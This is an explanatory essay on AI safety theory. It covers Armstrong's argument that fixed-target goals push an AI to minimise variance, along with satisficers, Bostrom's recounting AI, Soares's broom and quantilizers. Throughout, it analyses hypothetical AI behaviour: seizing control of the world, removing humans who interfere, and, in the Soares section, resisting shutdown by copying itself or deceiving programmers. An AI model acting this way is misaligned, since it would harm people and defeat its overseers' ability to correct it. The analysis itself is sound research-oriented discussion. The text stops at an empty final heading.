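# Stuart Armstrong's argument that variance minimisation is dangerous optimisation

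## Why asking for a fixed amount seemed safe, and the early doubts, 2011 to 2017

In AI safety research, a fixed-target goal is the goal of bringing some quantity to a set value, where too much is bad as well as too little. For example, a factory AI might be told to make exactly 15 widgets. This seems much safer than telling it to make as many widgets as possible. In 2021 the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued, in a short post called *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, that such a goal is less safe than it looks. In an uncertain world the number of widgets varies, and an AI can make it vary less by taking control of the world. Armstrong and several other writers had come close to this point in the previous ten years.

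### Agents that compare averages

The debate concerns idealised agents that have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by their expected utility, which is the average of its utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose utility is the number of widgets. One plan yields either 10 or 20 widgets with equal probability, and another yields 14 for certain. Their expected utilities are 15 and 14, so a maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, chooses the first plan.

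The quantity in a utility function is usually a proxy for something else. A factory's owner wants a healthy business and counts widgets because, in ordinary conditions, more widgets mean a healthier business. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we care about once somebody optimises it. A widget maximiser, for example, would keep making widgets after the warehouses were full and nobody was buying. Armstrong's 2021 post does not mention the law, but the law helps explain why "make 15" sounds safer than "make as many as possible". In the familiar examples, the measure stops tracking the real aim at extreme values, far from the conditions in which anybody had reason to trust it. Fifteen widgets is not an extreme value, and a factory could make that many on an ordinary morning without harming its business or its neighbours.

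### The variables left out of the goal

Armstrong later took as his starting point a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell made it in one of the replies to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which the website Edge published in November 2014. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of mythology that harmed engineering. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in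 the lamp and of King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

Let *x* be the number of widgets a factory makes and *y* the cubic metres of water left in the river beside it. The river starts with 100 cubic metres and each widget uses one, so *x* + *y* = 100. The agent's utility is *x*, so its best plan is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. It drains the river because widgets require water and its utility doesn't depend on how much water is left. If widgets needed no water, a maximiser would have no reason to touch the river, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" and not "always".

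If utility is instead highest at *x* = 15 and falls on both sides, the best plan leaves *y* at 85, which lowers the river slightly and bothers no one. Russell's remark does not hold in this case. Armstrong opened his 2021 post with this doubt, noting that things might be different when the variables need only take "plausible" values. But the example makes a fixed target look safer than it is, because it assumes that one cubic metre always gives one widget, that the agent knows the count perfectly, and that no one interrupts production. Problems arise when the agent has to act without that certainty.

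### Agents that stop at good enough

Another way to ask for less is to keep the goal and change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who observed that people mostly settle for an answer that is good enough. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, published on the forum LessWrong in October 2011, begins by granting the appeal of such an agent. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips and its threshold is 9. Once it is 90% sure of having built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the threshold, so it has no need to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

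Armstrong's worry was about satisficers that can rewrite their own programs. Write *U* for the utility function and E for the expected value. His claim was that

E(*U*, if some agent maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U*, if that agent only satisfices *U*).

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes one with lower expected utility. If a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold, it could carry out the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximiser, which would do at least as well. For a self-improving agent, becoming a maximiser may be much easier. Armstrong allowed one exception, where other agents punish an agent for being a maximiser. Otherwise, he concluded, we should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless somebody has programmed a very good ban on their turning themselves into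 maximisers.

The inequality is sound for an agent that can do everything the satisficer can. But it supports a weaker claim than the title, because it shows that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option for a satisficer, not that the satisficer has any reason to prefer it. Readers noticed this at once, and one asked why an agent already above its threshold would not stay as it was. The reply in the thread was that staying as it was might not reach the threshold, whereas rewriting itself as a maximiser would.

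A commenter called BruceyB then gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally cannot turn down the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected total before the toss is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, so its expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser. Armstrong liked the example and added it to the post.

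However, the example depends heavily on Sally's threshold being 9, the best average anyone can get from this game. If it were 8.5, she would already meet it and have no reason to change. The example therefore shows pressure towards maximising when the threshold is close to the best result available, but it is little evidence about an agent with an easy target. Another reader pointed out that Sally would not have to rewrite anything if she chose a whole strategy in advance instead of deciding move by move, because she could then plan from the start to refuse the 9. Armstrong agreed, but concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. A further reply noted that when several strategies meet the threshold, the agent can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

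That rule is itself a weak spot, because the definition of a satisficer does not supply one. If a paperclip factory and a conquered planet both clear the threshold, the agent is indifferent between them. Someone in the thread suggested that a satisficer should at least prefer options that keep it above the threshold later on. The reply was that such an agent could reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, since its expected utility cannot fall if it never receives new information. Another commenter pointed out that banning self-rewriting would not solve the problem either, because the satisficer could leave its own code alone and build a separate maximiser.

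The longest argument under the post was about the meaning of "satisficer". Armstrong put the threshold on expected utility, but many readers took the word to mean an agent whose utility stops rising once it has enough. The two can behave very differently. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of winning 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and otherwise nothing, yields 10 paperclips on average, so it meets the threshold of 9 for Armstrong's satisficer. An agent that counts every paperclip after the ninth as worthless sees almost no value in the gamble and would much rather have 9 ordinary paperclips. One critic argued that the whole result came from giving the satisficer a maximiser's utility function and then adding contentment as a separate rule, which the agent had every reason to drop. The critic proposed building contentment into the function, for instance with a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips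 lies between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An agent with that function would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, since a maximiser would overshoot that range.

Armstrong replied that the critic's agent was just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, one that has a fixed ceiling. Satisficers in his sense tend to become maximisers, and satisficers in the critic's sense already are maximisers, so only a dispute about language remained. The critic agreed. The point about definitions is fair, but the critic's agent has a fixed-target goal and does avoid the runaway production that makes a paperclip maximiser frightening. Whether it is safe depends on what else a bounded maximiser might do.

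### Never quite certain of having finished

Armstrong had given a short answer near the top of the same post. He wrote that a maximiser with unbounded utility would fill the universe with paperclips, and one with bounded utility would "obsessively count the ones it has already". He didn't explain why, but an example shows the likely reasoning. Suppose that utility is the number of paperclips up to a ceiling of 9, and that the agent has made 9 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted and has only 8. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 8 = 8.99. Making another paperclip or counting again might raise this figure, which reaches 9 only if the agent is certain that it has at least 9 paperclips.

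Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Armstrong had thanked in the 2011 post, developed the idea at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered a series of increasingly modest instructions to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. If the goal is to make at least one million paperclips, the AI has no reason to stop at a million, because extra paperclips reduce the chance that it has somehow made too few. The obvious fix is to ask for exactly one million, so that making more would fail the goal. The AI then stops making paperclips but keeps working. It can recount them, inspect each one for defects, and build ever more computing hardware to search for obscure ways it might have gone wrong, such as having false memories or hallucinating the whole production run.

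The argument depends on Bostrom's claim that a sensible reasoner would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. The philosopher John Danaher quoted the passage when he summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, expected utility is just the probability of success. A recount that raises this probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 adds 0.0000009, while stopping adds nothing, so a maximiser recounts. Bostrom thought the result could be what he called infrastructure profusion, in which the AI converts large parts of the reachable universe into equipment in the service of a trivial goal.

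Widening the target does not help much. An AI that must make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips can still be unsure whether its total is in that range. Bostrom also considered an AI that stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success, which is close to Armstrong's satisficer. He objected that the first plan it finds might be the one that maximises the probability of success, since that plan also passes the 95% test. This objection is weaker than the one about exact targets, because it shows only that the AI could choose the dangerous plan, whereas in the recounting argument the AI has a reason to keep checking its count.

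Danaher was unsure whether outlandish possibilities would become probable once the agent is advanced enough, and it is hard to say what standard should decide. The recounting argument makes the strong assumption that the AI gives up nothing it values by checking more. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, listed the underlying problem among the topics for further research: how to ask for ten paperclips without also asking for the universe to be used for slightly better odds of success.

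In 2017 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a simpler illustration of the idea in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). He described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and asked his audience to imagine the spell as a computer program. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the average score each available action would bring and picks one that does well. In the film the workshop floods, which Soares thought was fairly realistic as fictional depictions of AI go.

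Soares saw two faults in the broom's program. The first, a point the talk quotes from Russell, is that the score omits nearly everything else Mickey cares about. A fuller score would subtract 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, among many other things. The second is that the broom maximises its average score. If it is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that figure, since the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. It will do this even though the goal appears to have a natural end, with no extra points for additional buckets. The damage requires both faults, because a broom whose score properly penalised flooding would stop pouring. Soares drew the practical lesson that under this kind of optimisation even small errors in the score have large effects. Mickey had wanted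 the broom to "not try too hard", and Soares linked that wish to research on mild optimisation, which covers any design meant to pursue a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it.

The talk also considers an agent that uses its spare effort to manage the people around it, not just to recount. Mickey threatens the broom's score when he tries to stop it. Soares said that a system able to foresee this would have an incentive to prevent the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to the internet or deceiving its programmers.

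Armstrong's obsessive counter, Bostrom's AI and the broom all act from the same incentive. Any remaining doubt about success keeps expected utility below its maximum, and a capable agent with nothing better to do can usually find some way to reduce that doubt. None of the three writers had a way to say how much the reduction is worth when the goal is a number like 15. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, making 14 widgets scores the same as making none. This scoring also draws attention to the agent's doubts about what it has already made, and away from the suppliers, machines and people that cause the count to vary. A simple formula that separated the average number of widgets from the spread around it would have shown where the incentive comes from, but Armstrong did not publish one until 2021.

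## Armstrong's 2021 argument, step by step

Armstrong published *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* on 8 June 2021 and thanked Rebecca Gorman for a conversation that helped him clarify the idea. He first raised his doubt about Russell's remark, then gave an example.

### Five ways to make widgets

The AI in Armstrong's example builds widgets and can choose among five policies. Building them conventionally yields 10 widgets, building them efficiently yields 15, and using innovative methods yields 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world and optimising the universe for widgets yields 10⁶⁰.

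An AI that maximises widgets would benefit from the takeover. Armstrong added that a high limit doesn't help much, because an AI that aims for only 10,000 widgets still benefits from more control of the world. His general rule was that the more unusual the values an AI aims to reach, the more it gains from "strong control over the universe". This is a rule of thumb at best, since a factory that normally makes 15 widgets can reach the unusual value of 0 by closing for the day.

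Armstrong granted that an AI with a target of 15 widgets, or anything from 20 to 30, seems to have less reason to seek control and might just "do its job". His list of policies supports this. If the AI's utility is minus the square of the difference between its output and 15, the function he went on to use, then efficient production scores 0, conventional production −25, and dominating the industry −99,700,225. Taking over the world is the worst policy because it produces far too many widgets.

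The only takeover this AI might choose is a sixth policy, not on the list, of seizing the world and making exactly 15 widgets. If efficient production always yielded 15, the sixth policy would only tie with it at 0. Armstrong's argument depends on real production not always yielding the same number.

### The formula

Armstrong wrote that "Eliezer and Nick and others", presumably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had already pointed out the danger in posts he could no longer find. They used stories in which an AI takes over the world and builds cameras to be sure that it made exactly 15 widgets. Some readers found these stories too extreme, so Armstrong looked for a simpler way to make the point and contributed a short piece of algebra. The first commenter was 95% sure that the point was somewhere in *Superintelligence*, and it is, in Bostrom's passage on recounting paperclips. The commenter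 welcomed a version that was easier to link to.

Let *v* be the number of widgets and let the utility be −(*v* − 15)². Utility is 0 when *v* is exactly 15. Missing by one widget costs 1 point, missing by two costs 4 and missing by ten costs 100. Random events push production up or down, so each policy gives the AI a range of possible values of *v*. Write *m* for their mean, E(*v*). The variance of *v* is the average squared distance from that mean, which equals E(*v*²) − *m*². The expected utility of a policy is then

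E[−(*v* − 15)²] = E[−*v*² + 30*v* − 225]

= −E(*v*²) + 30*m* − 225

= −var(*v*) − *m*² + 30*m* − 225

= −var(*v*) − (*m* − 15)².

The first line multiplies out the square. The second takes the average of each piece separately, the third replaces E(*v*²) with var(*v*) + *m*², and the last gathers the terms in *m* into a square. (Armstrong's own middle line has 2E(*v*) where it should have 30E(*v*), but his result is correct.)

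The term (*m* − 15)² measures how far average production is from the target. Armstrong thought the AI could handle this term by doing its job under a policy safe for humans. The other term, var(*v*), measures the spread around the average, and it lowers the AI's utility even when average production is exactly 15. Nobody has told the AI to reduce variance, but it gains by doing so because its utility falls with the square of each miss. Armstrong concluded that it will want to push the variance down to a "very low, highly unusual value". His earlier rule implies that wanting an unusual value gives the AI a reason to seek control.

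Some invented numbers show how large the gain might be. The standard deviation in this table is the square root of the variance.

| Policy (illustrative) | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared miss of the mean | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 15 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Buffer stocks of parts and widgets | 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Steady production, slightly low | 14 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −1.25 |
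| Near-total control | 15 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.0001 |

Ordinary production could mean 13 widgets on half the days and 17 on the other half. With buffer stocks, the factory might be off by one widget on one day in four, and with near-total control, on one day in 10,000. The steady policy easily beats ordinary production, even though only ordinary production gets the average right. This AI would accept an average miss of up to about 1.9 widgets to get the same steadiness.

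Near-total control has the highest score, so a maximiser will choose it if there is no penalty for doing so. But the gain is tiny. Buffer stocks add 3.75 points to the score of ordinary production, and no policy can add more than another 0.25, because expected utility can never rise above 0. If the utility function also subtracted 0.3 points for drastic action, near-total control would score −0.3001 and buffer stocks would score higher. The penalty would have to be larger if the AI added up its scores over many days, since a gain of 0.25 a day comes to 250 points over 1,000 days. Armstrong's formula gives the direction of the incentive, but the strength of the incentive depends on numbers he did not supply.

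Someone would still have to define the penalty for drastic action. One commenter asked why an objective should leave out any variables when it could include them all and give some a low weight. The reply was that nobody thinks the missing variables are worthless, but "we don't have a way to express all the things we care about" in mathematics or code. Defining the penalty is a milder form of this problem. It doesn't require a complete list of human values, and the size of the penalty can be rough, but the definition has to cover every drastic plan that a very capable AI might think of.

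### Whether every target penalises variance

Armstrong added in a footnote that the square is not essential. To make an AI aim for 15, we need a function that peaks at 15. He wrote that such a function is "concave-ish" there, and that this shape penalises spread. A concave function bends downwards everywhere, like a rounded hill, so spreading out the possible outcomes around the same mean can never raise its expected value. But a function can peak at 15 without having a rounded top.

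The utility −√|*v* − 15| has a sharp spike at 15 and flattens out on both sides, so the first widget away from 15 lowers it the most and each further widget lowers it by less. An even chance of 13 or 17 widgets has a variance of 4 and an expected utility of −√2, or about −1.41. A half chance of 15, with a quarter chance each of 11 and 19, has a variance of 8 and an expected utility of −(½ × √4) = −1. An agent with this utility therefore prefers the gamble with twice the variance. Tossing a coin to add or remove two widgets turns the first gamble into the second, so the agent would even give something up for the extra randomness. With the plain distance −|*v* − 15|, both gambles score −2 and the agent is indifferent.

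So the footnote is too strong if it means that every such agent prefers less variance to more. Under the spiked function, a guaranteed 15 widgets still scores 0, which no gamble can match. A guaranteed 15 also beats any gamble under every other function whose only peak is at 15. An agent therefore has a reason to remove all the variability if it can, but if it can remove only some, whether it has a reason to do so depends on the function's shape. Near a smooth, rounded peak, the penalty for a small miss is roughly proportional to the square of the miss, so Armstrong's formula approximates the score well there.

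Suppose instead that the AI has a tolerance band, so that it gets 1 point for any number of widgets from 20 to 30 and nothing otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability of landing in the band. A factory that makes 20 widgets on half of all days and 30 on the rest has a variance of 25 and an expected utility of 1. Another factory makes 25 on 99 days out of 100 and 40 on the other day. Its variance is only about 2.2, but its expected utility is 0.99. The AI prefers the first factory and has no reason to make it steadier, because it is already certain to land in the band. As with Bostrom's wider range of paperclips, an AI could rarely be that sure, but the most expected utility it could still gain is the probability of missing the band.

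### Variability and doubt

The formula calculates variance from the AI's own probabilities, which can be spread out for two reasons. The number of widgets may still vary, because a machine could break down tomorrow. Or the number may be fixed, with the widgets already in a box, but the AI may be unsure how many there are. Armstrong wrote about the first case, and the stories about cameras and endless recounts concern the second.

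Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the box holds 15 widgets, a 10% chance of 14 and a 10% chance of 16. Its expected utility is −0.2. If it opens the box and counts, it will find 15 with probability 0.8 and score 0, or find 14 or 16 with probability 0.2 and score −1. The average is still −0.2, so counting alone gains it nothing. But if it can then add a missing widget or remove an extra one, it can always finish with 15, and counting raises its expected utility by 0.2. Likewise, recounting Bostrom's paperclips raises the chance of success only if the AI can act on what it finds. Cameras watching a sealed, unalterable box would be useless to an AI whose utility depends on the widgets themselves, though valuable to one that scored points for being certain.

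In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained simple agents of both kinds, which received no outside reward and were scored only on their own beliefs about their surroundings. One test had an empty room next to a room of moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could stop a particle for good by tagging it. Agents rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them, but left them moving. Agents rewarded for keeping their beliefs settled on the same few states over time went looking for the particles and stopped them. In a test based on the video game *Doom*, agents of the second kind found and shot monsters.

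Armstrong's AI resembles the second type because it gains by changing what happens. The comparison is loose, since the agents in these experiments had no target like 15 and tried to settle everything their model of the world represented. The widget AI minimises only the variability of one number, so it can ignore a moving particle, or a person, that doesn't affect that number.

### From steady output to a takeover

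Armstrong wrote that in the real world lower variance "could translate to" building excess capacity, taking control of supply chains and removing any humans who might get in the way. He argued that few nations would tolerate a powerful AI that limited their power and potential, so most humans would end up being in the way. This step from the formula to a catastrophe is an assertion, because the algebra has no terms for suppliers or nations.

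The first part follows from a simple calculation. If a machine makes 15 widgets on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, and a day without widgets scores −15² = −225, the expected utility is −22.5. Adding an identical backup machine that fails independently raises it to −2.25, and a third machine raises it to −0.225. The AI gains from every spare machine it can get for free, though each gain is a tenth of the one before.

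Spare machines don't help against an event that stops all of them at once, such as a power cut or a government order to close the factory. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an order on any day, that risk lowers the AI's score by 0.225 points however many machines it has. People are then a source of variance that engineering cannot remove, which is probably the best case for Armstrong's next steps. The AI could make a closure less likely by seizing the government, but it could also follow the safety rules, explain itself to the inspectors or open a second factory in another country. Under the formula, the best policy is the one that leaves the least variance, and we need further facts about the world to know which one that is.

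People also keep production steady by repairing the machines and delivering the steel. Removing them would increase the variance in production until the AI had replaced them, and an attempted takeover might fail. The reasoning about nations also has a gap. In Armstrong's account, nations resist because the AI is already limiting their power, and their resistance then gives it a reason to remove them. But an AI that went no further than keeping spare machines and a full warehouse would give them little to resist. The conflict would start only if the AI expected to gain from the first provocative step even after allowing for the reaction.

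Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) showed in *SMiRL* that an agent can make its experience more predictable without controlling whatever disturbs it. They rewarded agents for reaching states similar to those already seen in the same episode. In Tetris, where a neglected board fills up unpredictably, the agent learned to clear rows and played almost perfectly. In Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. In a maze with pursuers, given an added bonus for exploring, it learned to find the door to a safe room that the pursuers could not enter. When Rhinehart and colleagues tried this method in their two rooms, the agent often hid in the empty one and left the particles alone.

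Hiding worked there because the agent was scored on what it saw. A widget AI's utility depends on the actual count, so it can't escape a shortage by looking away, but it can protect against one by keeping stock. Even so, Rhinehart and colleagues warned that agents like their particle-stoppers, if deployed without safeguards among living things, might learn to "trap or destroy them". They made an exception for an agent that expected to avoid more uncertainty by cooperating. No experiment in the paper tested this conjecture. It comes close to Armstrong's picture of humans as obstacles, but the exception leaves open whether removing people is the best way to reduce variance.

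A more general result supports this point. Many writers on AI risk hold that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it helps an agent achieve almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that this idea contains an important truth, but also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, the options are not ranked by power, so a general tendency to seek power does not help us predict what the agent will do. A full warehouse and a long contract with a supplier could be two such options. Armstrong's AI can still choose between them, because its formula ranks them by variance, but we cannot assume that the one with less variance brings more power.

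### Rivals

Another commenter thought Armstrong's point applied well beyond fixed targets. The commenter argued that any goal is likely to include some variance minimisation as a subgoal, if only because a rival AI, nation or company with different goals could take over the world. An AI able to take over probably takes seriously the possibility that somebody else will, and the commenter asked, "Could it prevent that scenario without taking over itself?"

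The comment is right that rivals matter to almost any goal, but "variance" is a misleading word for the reason. Suppose a widget maximiser will make 100 widgets unless a rival takes over, which has a 10% chance of happening and would leave it with none. Its average is 90. Stopping the rival raises the average to 100 and reduces the variance to zero, but the maximiser does it only to raise the average. The same maximiser would choose an even chance of 0 or 40 widgets over a certain 15, because the gamble averages 20. An AI with Armstrong's squared utility would take the 15. Only the second AI is averse to variance itself, which gives it a reason to seek control even without rivals.

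The last reply in the thread compared the commenter's question to an older thought experiment. A button on your table will give you absolute power, and you must decide whether to press it. More people answer no, according to the reply. You are then told that Hitler is sitting at the same table, looking at the button, and you must decide again. The second version makes pressing the button seem like a precaution because it leaves only two choices. An AI that could disable the button, or get others to help guard it, could answer the commenter's question without taking over.

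## Whether quantilizers and other mild optimisers escape the argument

A fixed target limits how much of something an agent wants, while mild optimisation limits how hard the agent searches for a way to get it. An agent can have either without the other. Armstrong's widget AI has a modest target but an unlimited search, since it picks whichever policy scores best. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* does not discuss an AI that searches less hard. To find out whether such an AI would escape the argument, we have to examine how the proposed designs would pursue the widget goal.

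### Picking at random from the better plans

The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action in a set a probability, such as the probability that a human in its place would take that action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from those, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, described the result as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer".

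Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out the rule formally. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions above the cut-off have *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, actions below it have *Q*(*a*) = 0, and an action exactly on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. So for every action

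*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action at most ten times likelier than it was in the base distribution. This also limits the harm it does. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which can be anything that is never negative. Then

E(*c*, quantilizer) = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*) = E(*c*, base)/*q*.

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from acting on the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody writes down *c*, which is the design's main attraction, because nobody could list all of Russell's forgotten variables.

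### Quantilizing the widget goal

Suppose that, of the plans a human manager might choose, 1 in 10,000 seizes near-total control, 20% involve buffer stocks, and the rest are ordinary production. In the earlier illustration of Armstrong's formula, these plans scored −0.0001, −0.25 and −4 respectively. A maximiser always picks near-total control because it scores highest. The table shows what a quantilizer does.

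| *q* | Chance of seizing control, per choice | Chance of at least one seizure in 1,000 independent choices | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the manager) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | −3.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 18% | −2.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | −0.248 |

A single choice by the 0.1-quantilizer is fairly safe and gets nearly all the available benefit. But over 1,000 such choices, the risk that it seizes control is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it chose once a day, it would probably seize control within three years.

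The last two rows show how a fixed target helps. Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a takeover ten times more likely but raises expected utility by only about 0.002, so the designers have little reason to do it. If the goal were to make as many widgets as possible, and a takeover yielded 10⁶⁰ of them, each cut in *q* would seem to bring an enormous gain. Combining a modest target with a modest search therefore works better than using either alone.

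All of this depends on the invented figure of 1 in 10,000. Few factory managers would try to take over the world, and fewer could succeed. If the true figure were one in a billion, 1,000 choices by a 0.1-quantilizer would carry a risk of only 1 in 100,000. A base distribution from another source, such as a computer's list of every plan it could generate, might contain a much larger share of takeovers.

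MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. The risk adds up over many choices, and it can also build up within a single scheme. If a takeover requires five steps in a row, and a human would take each step one time in ten, a human would complete it by chance once in 100,000 tries. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses step by step will always complete it if each step ranks in the top 10% when its turn comes. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses the whole sequence at once would complete it at most once in 10,000 tries.

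Another way to set the cut-off is to keep every plan that scores within some margin of the best possible score. This is easy with a fixed target, because we know in advance that the best possible score is 0. But a strict margin is harmful unless some safe plan can meet it. With a margin of 0.3, buffer stocks and near-total control both pass, and an agent that samples from them in proportion to the base distribution seizes control about 1 time in 2,000. With a margin of 0.1, only near-total control passes, so the agent seizes control every time.

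### When the guarantee fails

The limit on harm counts every unlisted effect of an action as a harm. Carey asked what happens when some of these effects are good. Suppose half of the human plans bring a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. These effects cancel out on average, so the humans' behaviour looks like a safe base. But if the harmful half ranks higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only from that half and does 100 of hidden harm every time. Carey proved that the quantilizer still has a guarantee if the hidden benefits have a known ceiling, though a higher ceiling weakens it. Without a ceiling, only copying the humans has a guarantee.

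Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations and a deliberately misleading score. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers imitated the human attempts that had scored best, and they beat the ordinary agent on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the human attempts on the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

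These experiments are small, and none of the agents could have seized anything. The results still support the claim that a quantilizer exploits a bad score less than a maximiser does. There is little evidence that it does more good than copying people.

### Quantilizers that build other agents

Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, since maximising is a good way to reach a threshold. MIRI replied that maximising is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it.

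Critics answer that a quantilizer has no special reason to build quantilizers either, since nothing in its design favours passing on the random choice or the value of *q* when it improves its own program or writes a new one. The two points are compatible. "Build a maximiser" is an action like any other, so a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as likely to do it as the humans it samples from. That limit is reassuring if the humans are factory managers who never write software, but much less so if they are engineers, who routinely write programs that search for the best schedule or the cheapest route.

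### Power-seeking without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more mathematical objection. Its simplest example uses the video game *Pac-Man*. The player's character can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser stays alive in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three endings require it to be alive. A satisficer that picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four it is as likely to die as to survive, so death is never the more likely result.

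The general theorem applies to a small set of outcomes and a larger one that contains *n* copies of it. The larger set might hold everything an agent could bring about after gaining power, and the smaller set everything it could bring about without power. Any utility function can be varied by shuffling which outcome gets which value. Among all the shuffled versions, at least *n* times as many make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for satisficers that choose uniformly at random above a threshold, and for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution over the available outcomes.

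Choosing an outcome uniformly at random and then steering towards it is very different from acting at random. If most outcomes require power, most outcomes chosen this way will too. A quantilizer that samples from human behaviour doesn't start from a uniform distribution, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also describes a tendency across shuffled goals, one of which might give full marks for 3 widgets and a flooded factory. We can't infer from it what an agent will do with one particular goal, such as the widget goal, which its designers didn't choose by shuffling.

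Turner later had reservations about how people would use these results. In a forum post also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, he wrote that conventional worries about utility maximisation were "subtly misguided" and that the focus on optimal policies was "a red herring for alignment". He still thought the theorems were informative about the default incentives of agents that care about outcomes.

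The theorems suggest a more practical worry, which applies even to a human base distribution. Suppose that out of every 10,000 plans in the base distribution, 9,990 achieve nothing, nine do the job safely, and one does it by seizing control. A plan picked at random is almost certainly harmless. But people run an AI to get something done, and if they discard the failures and rerun the system until a plan works, they will get a takeover one time in ten. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among the plans that work, and the harder the task, the less we know about those plans.

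One forum commenter called quantilization a dead end for a different reason. The commenter argued that an AI that wanted only a few trillion paperclips would still be in conflict with people who might shut it down, and that the most certain way to get the paperclips might be to remove unpredictable humans' ability to interfere. This is close to Armstrong's argument, and it assumes that the agent looks for the most certain plan, which a quantilizer doesn't do. A quantilizer would choose this plan only if it was already fairly common in its base distribution. Also, if no human has ever made a few trillion paperclips, a base distribution drawn from human behaviour would contain few plans that work.

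### Asking only for the right average

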